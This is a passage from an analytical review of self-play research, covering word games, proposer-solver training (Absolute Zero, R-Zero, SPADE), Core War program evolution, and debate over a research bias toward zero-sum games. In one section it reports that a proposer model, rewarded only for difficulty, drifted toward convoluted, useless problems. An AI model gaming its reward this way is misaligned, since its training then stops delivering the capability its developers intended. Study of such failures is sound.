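| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from copying and only 2.4 from self-play. Most of the gain from copying didn't depend on games, since copying non-game reasoning gave 15.3 points. On the Mistral model, copying non-game reasoning beat copying game reasoning by 5.8 points, and self-play did little to close the gap.

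The games still have two advantages over the non-game problems. They need no human answers, unlike the non-game problems, which came from collections that people had annotated. Training on the games also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score to 45.7, compared with 40.6 for the non-game problems, even though 43% of those were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the betting and trading games gave the teacher a lot of arithmetic to write out.

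The teacher's written reasoning mattered most. When the 4-billion-parameter model copied only the moves, its average fell to 28.8, far below its starting average. The teacher could already reason before it played any of these games, so copying its reasoning passed on an ability that competition in the games had not created.

The small contribution of self-play also depended on the learning method. With SPIRAL's running averages, it raised the same model only from 62.5 to 62.7, and it slightly lowered the scores of the Mistral and GLM models. With hundreds of variants, each one comes up too rarely for its own average to be reliable. Li and colleagues therefore combine recent results with a prediction:

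*b* = (*K*ȳ + κ*m*) / (*K* + κ).

Here ȳ is the average reward in *K* other recent games of the same variant, played from the same side. The prediction *m* is based on the variant's rules, its size and the side played. The constant κ, set to 4, determines how much weight the prediction gets. If four other games averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, then *b* = (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.3. The method also adjusts for how good the player's position was before each move.

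Even the 2.4-point gain may not come from training against an improving opponent. The main comparisons do not include a model that copied the games and then trained against a fixed opponent, or one that copied them and then trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Either might have gained just as much. The gain was also largest in logical deduction, which Li and colleagues consider most similar to the decisions in the games.

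The variety of game families had a larger effect than self-play. With the number of copied games held constant, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.1 when the games came from four families and 63.5 when they came from 23. Adding more games from the same families soon stopped helping. With all 29 families, about 1,000 games were enough for an average of 62.3, and several thousand more barely raised it. This test involved only copying, so the benefit of variety did not depend on playing against an opponent.

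Adding games did not always help in SPIRAL. Training on Kuhn Poker alone gave an average of 43.4, while training on both Kuhn Poker and Tic-Tac-Toe gave 41.3. With so few games, the choice of games may matter more than the number.

### Skills the models already had

Games might also help by drawing out skills that a model has learned from text but doesn't use reliably. A base model is trained on many worked solutions, but also on a lot of other text, so it may not answer a question in the way that works best. Rewarding it for winning could lead it to reason carefully more often without teaching it any new kind of reasoning.

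The gains in SPIRAL fit this explanation. Self-play added 8 to 10.5 points to three base models, but only 1.4 to 2 points to three models that their developers had already trained further. That training had probably brought out much of what self-play brings out in a base model. Limited room for improvement can't fully explain the smaller gains, because one of the further-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored only 23.9 before self-play.

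The game results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues measured how often versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Gemini-2.0-Flash at six games, only three of which were used in SPIRAL's training. The base version won 18.7% of the time, and the version trained by self-play on those three games won 59.5%. But a standard version trained to follow instructions, without SPIRAL's training, won 57.6%.

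Some of the base model's weakness probably came from making invalid moves rather than from a lack of strategy. In Pig Dice, where players roll a die repeatedly and lose the turn's points if they roll a 1, it won 0.2% of its games, while the standard version won 97.6%. At the start of SPIRAL's training, games averaged only 1.7 moves, which suggests that many ended because the model made an invalid move.

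Liu and colleagues argue instead that models learn a different skill from each game: spatial reasoning from Tic-Tac-Toe, probability from poker, and strategy from negotiation. When models trained on a single game played each other at unfamiliar games, different models did best at different games. Against Gemini, however, they performed almost equally well. At Snake, for example, which should favour spatial reasoning, the Tic-Tac-Toe model won 28.1% of its games, the poker model 27.7% and the negotiation model 26.4%. A general improvement in reasoning or in following the rules would explain these similar results better than three separate skills would.

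Language models can also gain from competition without taking part in it. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained specialised board-game programs by self-play, then turned the programs' searches into text that explained the best move, the alternatives and the likely replies. After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on this text, its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate at unfamiliar board games rose from 15% to 45%.

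A defender of the thesis can fairly say that competition produced the knowledge in those explanations. But the language model didn't need an opponent that improved alongside it. The board-game programs had learned no mathematics, so the model's gain in mathematics must have come from combining a way of reasoning with knowledge it already had.

The last row of SPIRAL's table is the best evidence that self-play does more than bring out existing skills. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the model's average to 46.0, and self-play then raised it to 48.1. The comparison does not include a model that kept training on mathematics, so the extra 2.1 points could reflect more training. A stronger test would check whether the model can solve problems after self-play that the base model fails in thousands of attempts.

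The evidence so far suggests that existing skills explain most of the large gains in base models. Variety explains part of the gain from copying games, and self-play avoids the narrowness of training against a fixed opponent because its opponent changes. None of the experiments shows that models benefit from the opponent's steady improvement rather than its variety.

### Programs that fight for memory

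Training changed the language model in all these experiments. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, instead kept the model fixed and used it to write programs, called "warriors", that compete in Core War, a game from 1984. The warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns carrying out one instruction each. The memory also holds the warriors' own instructions, so one warrior can overwrite another's and make it crash. Some warriors scatter lethal instructions throughout the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and others search for the enemy before they attack.

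A warrior's score depends on how long it survives and how many others survive with it. In a battle between *N* warriors that lasts *T* steps, those still running share *N*/*T* points at each step. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, each has earned 0.5 points by then, and the survivor earns another 1 by running alone to the end. Their scores add up to 2, as in Sims's contest for the cube.

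The system starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it. In each later round, it evolves a new warrior to defeat all the earlier winners, which stay fixed. Within a round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modifies existing warriors. The system sorts the results by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best of each type. The search worked less well when Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior, so it benefited from variety as well as competition.

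They first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96.3% of these warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. As in the word games with fixed opponents, learning to beat one opponent didn't produce a good general player.

In 96 longer runs, the warriors became more general from round to round, meaning that they could beat or tie a larger share of 317 human warriors. One of the best beat or tied about 85%. Generality rose even when each round used only the latest winner as the opponent, but training against up to ten earlier winners produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors. This agrees with the evidence from AlphaStar that old opponents help progress accumulate.

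At the same time, the warriors' behaviour converged. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written warriors. These scores became more alike across separate runs, and within each run they changed less and less. The warriors' code remained as varied as before, so different code was producing similar behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

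Part of the slowdown comes from the design. The second warrior faces only one opponent, so its whole score depends on that opponent. By the tenth round, the latest winner is one of ten opponents, and beating it matters much less to the total score. AlphaStar's league avoided this by choosing difficult opponents more often. The similarity between separate runs is harder to explain this way, and suggests that one general-purpose style works well against most opponents.

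The convergence was so weak that Kumar and colleagues had to combine many runs to detect it, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The process continued but was becoming less varied, the opposite of what open-ended growth would require. Core War can in principle run any computation, but this wide range of possible strategies was not enough to keep the competition producing very different ones.

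The warriors' generality also extended only to fighting other warriors. GPT-4.1 mini modified the programs, but its own weights stayed fixed, so it was no better at programming or anything else at the end than at the start.

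## Language models that set their own problems

In SPIRAL's word games, an improving opponent keeps each game challenging, but people had to supply the games. In another kind of self-play, one copy of a language model (the proposer) writes problems for another copy (the solver), and both copies learn together.

### Goals, programs and questions

This method is known as asymmetric self-play because the two copies have different jobs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that one agent could generate goals for another in navigation and control tasks. A simulator can check whether an agent has reached a goal, but problems written by a language model need some other check, because the model can write an ambiguous or impossible question or supply the wrong answer.

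Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python for this. A single model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 3]. The system can turn this into three kinds of problem:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
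- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct, such as [3, 1, 9].
- **Induction:** it sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes the program. Python then tests the program on pairs the solver has not seen.

The system rejects programs that cause errors or give different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it.

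*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two separate copies of a model. The copies take turns, and each stays frozen while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). There is no outside check on the answers, so the copy that solves the questions attempts each one several times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

### Paying for the right difficulty

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

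*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

In R-Zero, it depends on *p*, the share of attempts that give the most common answer:

*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½| − a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

Suppose the solver attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, a solve rate of 25%. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the correct answer is also the solver's most common answer, as the table assumes, R-Zero gives a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 before any penalty.

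| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards are meant to favour problems of medium difficulty, but they peak at different levels of difficulty. R-Zero gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right half the time, which is also where the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, with *p* being the solver's success rate. In Absolute Zero, the reward is highest for the hardest problem that the solver can still occasionally solve.

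The two roles are partly in conflict. Leaving aside some penalties, Absolute Zero's solver earns its success rate, *s*, on average and its proposer earns 1 − *s*, so their rewards add up to 1 as long as at least one attempt succeeds. They compete over solvable problems but share an interest in avoiding impossible ones. In R-Zero, both roles gain when the solver becomes more consistent on a hard question, until half its answers agree. Beyond that point, the proposer's reward falls as the solver becomes more consistent.

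These are therefore mixed-motive games, and *Agent0*, which presents a similar system, describes the arrangement as "symbiotic competition". The proposer's job is to make the solver better, and it doesn't have to solve anything itself. In Absolute Zero, the two roles share the same weights, which are trained to increase a weighted sum of their rewards.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The average score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, 10.2 for the 7-billion version and 13.2 for the 14-billion version. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the training problems were about programs. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while models trained on coding problems that people had collected gained only 0.65 points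 in mathematics on average.

This is impressive transfer, but some of it probably came from drawing out skills the models already had, as in SPIRAL. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to about 46.8 overall. The standard version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7 without this self-play. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on mathematics problems people had collected.

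The *R-Zero* project page gives results after each round of training. Each score below is the average of a mathematics score and the scores on three tests of broader knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before | With an untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.10 | 30.83 | 34.27 | 34.92 | 34.64 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.49 | 36.43 | 37.93 | 38.45 | 38.73 |

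Training the proposer helped, since an untrained one produced only about half of the first round's gain. But the first round accounted for 95% of the smaller model's final gain and 81% of the larger one's, and the smaller model's average fell slightly in the third round.

### Long questions and wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on R-Zero, say in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that both methods often plateau quickly and may even get worse with further training. They found that the variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by how many different pairs of words they contained, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but mainly because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the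 added length rather than to any need for deeper reasoning.

Majority voting can also reward mistakes. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but five of the solver's eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. R-Zero then rewards the solver for answering 12, which makes the mistake more common. It also gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 for the question, since *p* is 5/8. If all eight attempts had given 12, R-Zero would have treated the question as too easy. The proposer's reward measures how much the solver's answers vary, which is a poor guide to what the solver needs to learn. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar criticism for models that learn to use tools, because a solver's uncertainty doesn't show whether a problem requires a tool.

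Checking only the proposer's work may not be enough to keep training stable. *Survive or Collapse* reports that a proposer with access to the true answers made training collapse faster when the solver still learned from agreement among its own answers. Clean problems apparently let the solver settle most quickly on answers that were consistent but wrong. The paper concludes that controlling which data enter training matters more for stability than adjusting the reward.

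Absolute Zero avoids false answers because Python computes the correct ones. But a problem with a correct answer can still be pointless. Bailey and colleagues studied this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. When they based the proposer's reward only on the solve rate, statements of the form "A or B or C" rose from under 10% of its problems to more than 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver got more problems it could learn to solve, but they helped it less with the theorems the researchers wanted it to prove.

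### Human examples, target problems and documents

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent drift by adding a little human data. Their method, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, selected for medium difficulty. The human-written examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

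| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE is a 2025 method whose proposer writes questions from documents and takes the correct answers from the same documents. Yu and colleagues copied the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE report, so small differences from the other rows may not mean much. They report that R-Few kept the length and variety of its questions stable. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same few thousand human examples without self-play, so it can't show how much of the gain over R-Zero came from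 improvements in the generated questions.

Bailey and colleagues gave the proposer something to aim at. They collected 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean and asked the proposer to write a simpler, related problem for each one the solver had not yet proved. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the product

*R* = *R*<sub>solve</sub> × *R*<sub>guide</sub>.

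The first factor is normally 1 − *s*. It is zero if nobody solves the problem or if the problem's solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. At a solve rate of 25%, the factor is normally 0.75. A clear and relevant problem with a Guide score of 0.9 would then earn 0.675, while a convoluted one with a score of 0.2 would earn 0.15.

With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. But the smaller model generated 6.3 million proofs to get there, many of them for the test statements themselves, while the larger model had no such practice. The fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements, which left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million attempts. The guided method solved almost 10% of those after 8 million attempts.

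The Guide seems to have mattered less than the targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the share of statements each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data, so the 1.6-point gap is modest evidence that the Guide helped. With neither the targets nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The fitted curves level off by assumption, so they aren't evidence that progress has a ceiling.

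The solver's training method also mattered. With one common method, its answers to a problem became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it solved nearly every problem either every time or never. The proposer then earned no reward and had nothing to learn from.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had the proposer write whole environments as Python programs, including games that take several moves. It also writes a hint for each one, and part of its reward is the difference that the hint makes:

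regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

If the solver scores 0.25 without the hint and 0.75 with it, the regret is 0.5. The solver with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's second agent, so impossible games and mastered ones again have a regret of zero. Regret makes up only 40% of the reward, and the other 60% depends on whether the solver wins about half the time.

The proposer also receives a memory of earlier high-regret environments and documents from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts. The table shows averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

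| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| 400 hand-built environments | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The largest model gained 8.1 points, but mainly on puzzles that test much the same skills as the generated games. Its scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems each rose by only about 1 point. For the two smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches of training because the hints often didn't help. Those models improved anyway, so the rest of the system must have contributed much of their gain.

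When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, the largest model's average score fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Without them, the proposer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By one measure, a hundred of its environments were equivalent to only four distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents.

### What the proposer adds

These failures are evidence against the idea that a model can keep learning just by setting itself problems of the right difficulty. The solve rate can stay in the useful range while the problems become repetitive, convoluted or wrong. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the competitive part of the reward led the proposer to make problems difficult without making them useful. The systems that did better relied on something outside the two players, such as a proof checker, documents or target problems.

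A defender of self-play can reply that such anchors extend the process without replacing it, and the experiments support this. In Bailey and colleagues' work, a frozen proposer was better than none, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, and a proposer that kept learning did better even without the Guide. Turning off the proposer's training also hurt R-Few more than any other change Yu and colleagues tested. In SPADE, a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, raised the average only to 53.0, but this is weaker evidence because the fixed set also lacked the memory of earlier environments.

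An adaptive proposer therefore adds something that a fixed supply of problems lacks. But it doesn't meet the strong version of the thesis, which requires growth without human task design. People wrote the documents and most of the mathematics behind the Lean targets. Bailey and colleagues also adjusted the Guide's instructions by hand. They read generated problems during a long test run and instructed the Guide to mark down problems that had the flaws they found.

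Supplying anchors takes much less work than writing every problem, and some anchors could last a long time. Lean can check proofs far harder than any in these experiments, and mathematicians have plenty of unsolved problems to use as targets. The Guide may become outdated sooner. Bailey and colleagues kept it frozen but expect that, for the hardest problems, it would have to learn which stepping stones are useful. Liu and colleagues expect the proposer's environments to remain limited by what its base model can write. They also acknowledge that their tests measure performance on fixed tasks, which can't show whether a model's reasoning would keep improving.

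## Did the argument steer research towards competition?

Generated worlds, varied traffic and problems that a model writes for itself can all give a learner suitable tasks without a rival. Yet many of the best-known experiments with several learning agents are zero-sum games. Perhaps the autocurriculum argument encouraged researchers to choose them. That suspicion combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

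- **Research favoured zero-sum games.** A count of papers, citations or benchmarks could show this, if there is something to compare it with, such as another field.
- **Researchers gave the autocurriculum argument as a reason.** The wording of their papers can show this directly.
- **The argument made them choose competition more often.** This requires an estimate of what the same researchers would have studied if they had never met the argument.

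### How strong was the preference?

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in detail that research favoured competition. They say machine learning has concentrated on two-player zero-sum games, in which players have no opportunity to learn to cooperate. They list backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft among the most renowned achievements of multi-agent research. They want AI researchers to pay more attention to problems in which people or machines can improve their joint welfare, a field they call Cooperative AI.

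To show how unusual pure conflict is, they use a catalogue of simple games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes. There are 24 possible rankings per player, so 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the names of either player's options doesn't change the game, so each game is counted four times and there are only 144 different games. In a game of pure conflict, one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's. One ranking therefore determines the other, and there are only 24 / 4 = 6 such games, about 4%. Another six are games of pure common interest, and the other 132 are mixed. With three or more players, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of them can usually gain at the expense of another.

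This shows that most possible games leave some room for cooperation, but it doesn't show that most important situations do. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world. Pure conflict can also be worth studying even if it is rare. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that research on poker produced counterfactual regret minimisation, a learning method that others have since used to improve algorithms for mixed-motive games.

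They also compared what different fields cite. Using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", they grouped multi-agent papers roughly by how much the agents' interests conflicted. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

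The gap is large, but a paper may cite work on games it doesn't study. Suppose 100 papers on cooperation each cite AlphaGo and nine papers on cooperative games. Ten per cent of those citations go to work on a zero-sum game, although none of the 100 papers studies one. Famous results attract passing citations like these, and many of the famous multi-agent results in machine learning came from zero-sum games. Even at face value, 85–90% of the citations went to other multi-agent work. The measure therefore suggests that machine learning leaned towards conflict more than other fields did, not that it studied little else.

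Researchers in other parts of the multi-agent field had no special preference for competition, but they neglected mixed-motive problems by focusing on common interest. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus urged her colleagues to study both. Dafoe and colleagues recount that a 2005 review by Panait and Luke of how cooperating agents learn still dealt mostly with common interest.

Even in reinforcement learning, the preference for competition may have been weakening by 2020. Dafoe and colleagues describe the field as "naturally reorienting" towards Hanabi, Overcooked and team games, with growing interest in mixed-motive subjects such as alliances and tax policy. Leibo and colleagues had published their argument in March 2019, so if it did steer researchers towards competition, other influences were stronger.

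*Competing for pixels* (2024), which applies self-play to picking out objects in images, is less encouraging. It describes self-play research as mostly focused on existing zero-sum games, such as chess, Go, poker and hide-and-seek. Both descriptions could be right, because self-play is only one part of multi-agent research and developed alongside such games.

Anyone making such a count must also decide how to classify team games. Hide-and-seek sets one team against another, but its designers call it "mixed competitive and cooperative". *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that hiders often divided the work of building a shelter, with each bringing its own box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Classifying the experiment as "conflict" would overlook this cooperation.

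### From "competition and cooperation" to "competing agents"

Leibo and colleagues attribute autocurricula to "competition and cooperation" from the abstract onwards. They call for a shift from studying single agents to studying several, and express no preference for competition. But they discuss zero-sum self-play at length, so a hurried reader could easily think their argument is about competition.

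Six months later, the hide-and-seek paper cited them for a narrower idea. Baker and colleagues write that evolutionary arms races create autocurricula in which "competing agents continually create new tasks for each other", and give backgammon, Go, Dota and StarCraft as successes. They say that success in simple physical worlds inspires confidence that the process could eventually give agents "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills". This is the strong version of the thesis, and at least one well-known project used it as a reason to build a competitive game.

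The term also became narrower. *Neural Auto-Curricula* (2021), which cites both 2019 papers, presents a method that learns to find autocurricula in two-player zero-sum games. This shows how people had begun to use the word, but not why the method's developers chose such games.

By 2026, some researchers were citing the hide-and-seek experiment for the general idea that competition creates a curriculum. Li and colleagues, who built GameSmith, give three reasons for training language models on zero-sum games. A program can check who won, play generates unlimited data, and an opponent that improves along with the model "naturally leads to a curriculum process", for which they cite AlphaZero and hide-and-seek. Only the curriculum is a reason to prefer a game with an opponent, because a program can also score the cooperative game Hanabi and generate unlimited games of it.

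The idea also spread without the 2019 papers. Liu and colleagues describe SPIRAL as generating "an automatic curriculum of stronger opponents", but they cite neither the original argument nor the hide-and-seek paper. They place their work in a line from TD-Gammon through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five. Bansal and colleagues called self-play a "perfect curriculum" in 2017, two years before the word "autocurriculum" appeared.

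More general works repeat the idea as common knowledge. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes self-play in two-player zero-sum games as producing a "natural open-ended curriculum". *Learning to Play* uses the curriculum to explain why AlphaGo Zero trained in days when AlphaGo had needed weeks or even months. That comparison is weak evidence because the two programs also had different networks, but it does show how readily people credit an improving opponent with a program's success.

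Some researchers accepted the idea but chose not to use competition. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) credits self-play with an automated curriculum, but notes that many control problems have no natural game to play. It instead presents a way to choose goals for a single learner. On navigation tasks for a simulated four-legged "ant", this method did significantly better than GoalGAN, in which a second network proposes the goals. GoalGAN had earlier outperformed methods in which one agent challenges another.

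The critics also narrowed the argument to competition. Dafoe and colleagues write that competition provides "a smooth, motivating, and scalable curriculum", and the initials and year in their citation match those of the 2019 paper. Three of that paper's four authors, Hughes, Leibo and Graepel, also worked on the critique, so the narrowing can't be explained as a misreading by outsiders. But Dafoe and colleagues use the point to support research on cooperation. They argue that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperation within them, so it may be a good way to teach agents to cooperate. They worry that the agents would also learn to coerce others.

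Four of the researchers who wrote the critique repeated the call for cooperative research in *Nature* in 2021, with two new colleagues. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they believed cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI. Researchers could accept this view and still train agents through competition between groups, provided they design the contest to teach cooperation and test whether it does.

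These papers show that the narrowing happened in several projects, but they are a small, non-random sample. To find out how common the narrowing is, someone could collect every paper that cites the 2019 argument and classify the sentences that cite it. Many of these citations are probably passing mentions that had no bearing on the choice of game.

### Other reasons to choose a contest

Researchers had good reasons to study zero-sum games before anyone wrote about autocurricula. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that one reason may be how tractable the mathematics is. In matching pennies, suppose Row shows heads with probability *x*. Its average score is 2*x* − 1 if Column shows heads and 1 − 2*x* if Column shows tails. The score *v* that Row can guarantee can't be more than either of these:

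*v* ≤ 2*x* − 1 and *v* ≤ 1 − 2*x*.

Adding the two gives 2*v* ≤ 0, so Row can't guarantee more than zero. Row guarantees exactly zero by choosing *x* = ½, and can work this out without guessing what Column will do.

Larger two-player zero-sum games work the same way, with one inequality for each of the opponent's options. The result is a linear program, which computers can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Its solution gives a player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium and the minimum score that strategy guarantees.

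In a two-player zero-sum game with several equilibria, each player can safely follow any of them without knowing which one the other has chosen. The two people in the narrow passage do need to know, because they collide if they follow different equilibria.

This gives researchers a clear definition of perfect play and an assurance that it would be safe against any opponent, though Go is still hard because its table is far too large to write down. In a mixed-motive or cooperative game, researchers must first decide which equilibrium they want, and then work out how agents that have never met could find it.

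Contests are also easier to score than cooperation. TD-Gammon played a former world champion and OpenAI Five played the reigning ones, and anyone can understand the results. Cooperative skills, such as giving way to other drivers, have no world champion to test an agent against. A Hanabi agent can do well with its training partner and badly with a stranger, so it isn't obvious which score to report. Dafoe and colleagues accept that research on cooperation needs new environments in which success is measurable as well as learnable.

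Convenience and publicity probably mattered as well, though it is hard to say how much each did. People had already invented and balanced the games, board games take very little compute to simulate, and beating a champion makes headlines. Ease of simulation can't fully explain the focus on competition, because cooperative environments such as Hanabi and the small Overcooked kitchens also take little compute, while StarCraft takes a lot.

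These older causes fit the order of events better. Backgammon, chess and Go programs had all beaten or seriously challenged human champions before 2019. Dafoe and colleagues wrote the first draft of their critique in August 2019, five months after the autocurriculum argument appeared and a month before the hide-and-seek paper. The preference they criticise must have been largely in place already. The argument could still have strengthened that preference or helped keep it from fading.

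### Could anyone measure the effect?

A natural test would be to compare research groups before and after 2019. The figures below are invented to show how this would work.

| | Share of multi-agent papers on zero-sum games, 2014–2018 | Share in 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that cited the argument | 40% | 50% |
| Groups that did not cite it | 40% | 35% |

Groups that cited the argument moved 10 points towards zero-sum games, while the others moved 5 points away from them. If both sets of groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the argument's effect was 15 points. But a group that has already decided to study contests has more reason to cite an argument for studying them. The choice of game may therefore have led to the citation, in which case the 15-point difference could appear even if the argument had changed nobody's mind.

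Project proposals written before the work began would be better evidence, since they might show which games the researchers considered and why they rejected some. Interviews could also help, though people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were. Neither would provide a controlled comparison, which would need similar researchers who differed only in whether they had encountered the argument. All these tests also measure only the influence of the 2019 paper. The belief that agents learn well from an improving opponent is much older, so there is no clear period before it to use for comparison.

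The authors' own work is evidence against a strong effect. Leibo and Hughes had studied apple commons and other social dilemmas before 2019, and Leibo and colleagues cite that research in their argument. The Hanabi Challenge, which also appeared in 2019, proposed a purely cooperative game as a test for AI research. But specialists in social dilemmas are the least likely to overlook the cooperative half of their own argument, so their work is a poor guide to how others read it.

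The argument probably added only a little to a preference for competition that had older and stronger causes. Confidence in that judgement should be low without a controlled comparison, and the effect may have varied between fields. A larger effect is most plausible in self-play for language models. Prestige explains little there, because researchers don't train a model on three-card poker to beat a poker champion. Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish SPIRAL from programs designed for superhuman play at a particular game, and treat competitive pressure as a way to help models learn to reason. Their choice depends on a belief about what models learn from opponents, although they seem to have taken that belief from the older tradition of self-play.

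### Support for cooperative research

Research on competition can draw support from funders interested in cooperation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge support for SPIRAL from the Cooperative AI Foundation. All three of SPIRAL's training games are zero-sum, though Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as a next step. They also thank the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Schmidt AI2050 Fellows programme and several companies, including Microsoft and Sony. They do not say how much each funder gave or what it hoped to gain.

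The research programme the critics called for is still active. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, whose more than 40 authors include Hughes and Leibo. They also include Michael Dennis, who helped develop the maze-building contest PAIRED, and Adam Gleave, who trained adversaries to beat simulated wrestlers. Researchers known for competitive methods are evidently also interested in the wider problems of multi-agent AI. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites this report, the critique of 2020 and the *Nature* comment of 2021.

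This evidence doesn't show how much money goes to cooperative research, or whether its share of funding has grown since 2020. Finding out would require classifying grants from many funders by the kind of game each project studied, and SPIRAL shows that a funder's name doesn't reliably indicate the kind of game. Grant data would also omit what companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own research, which produced AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents.
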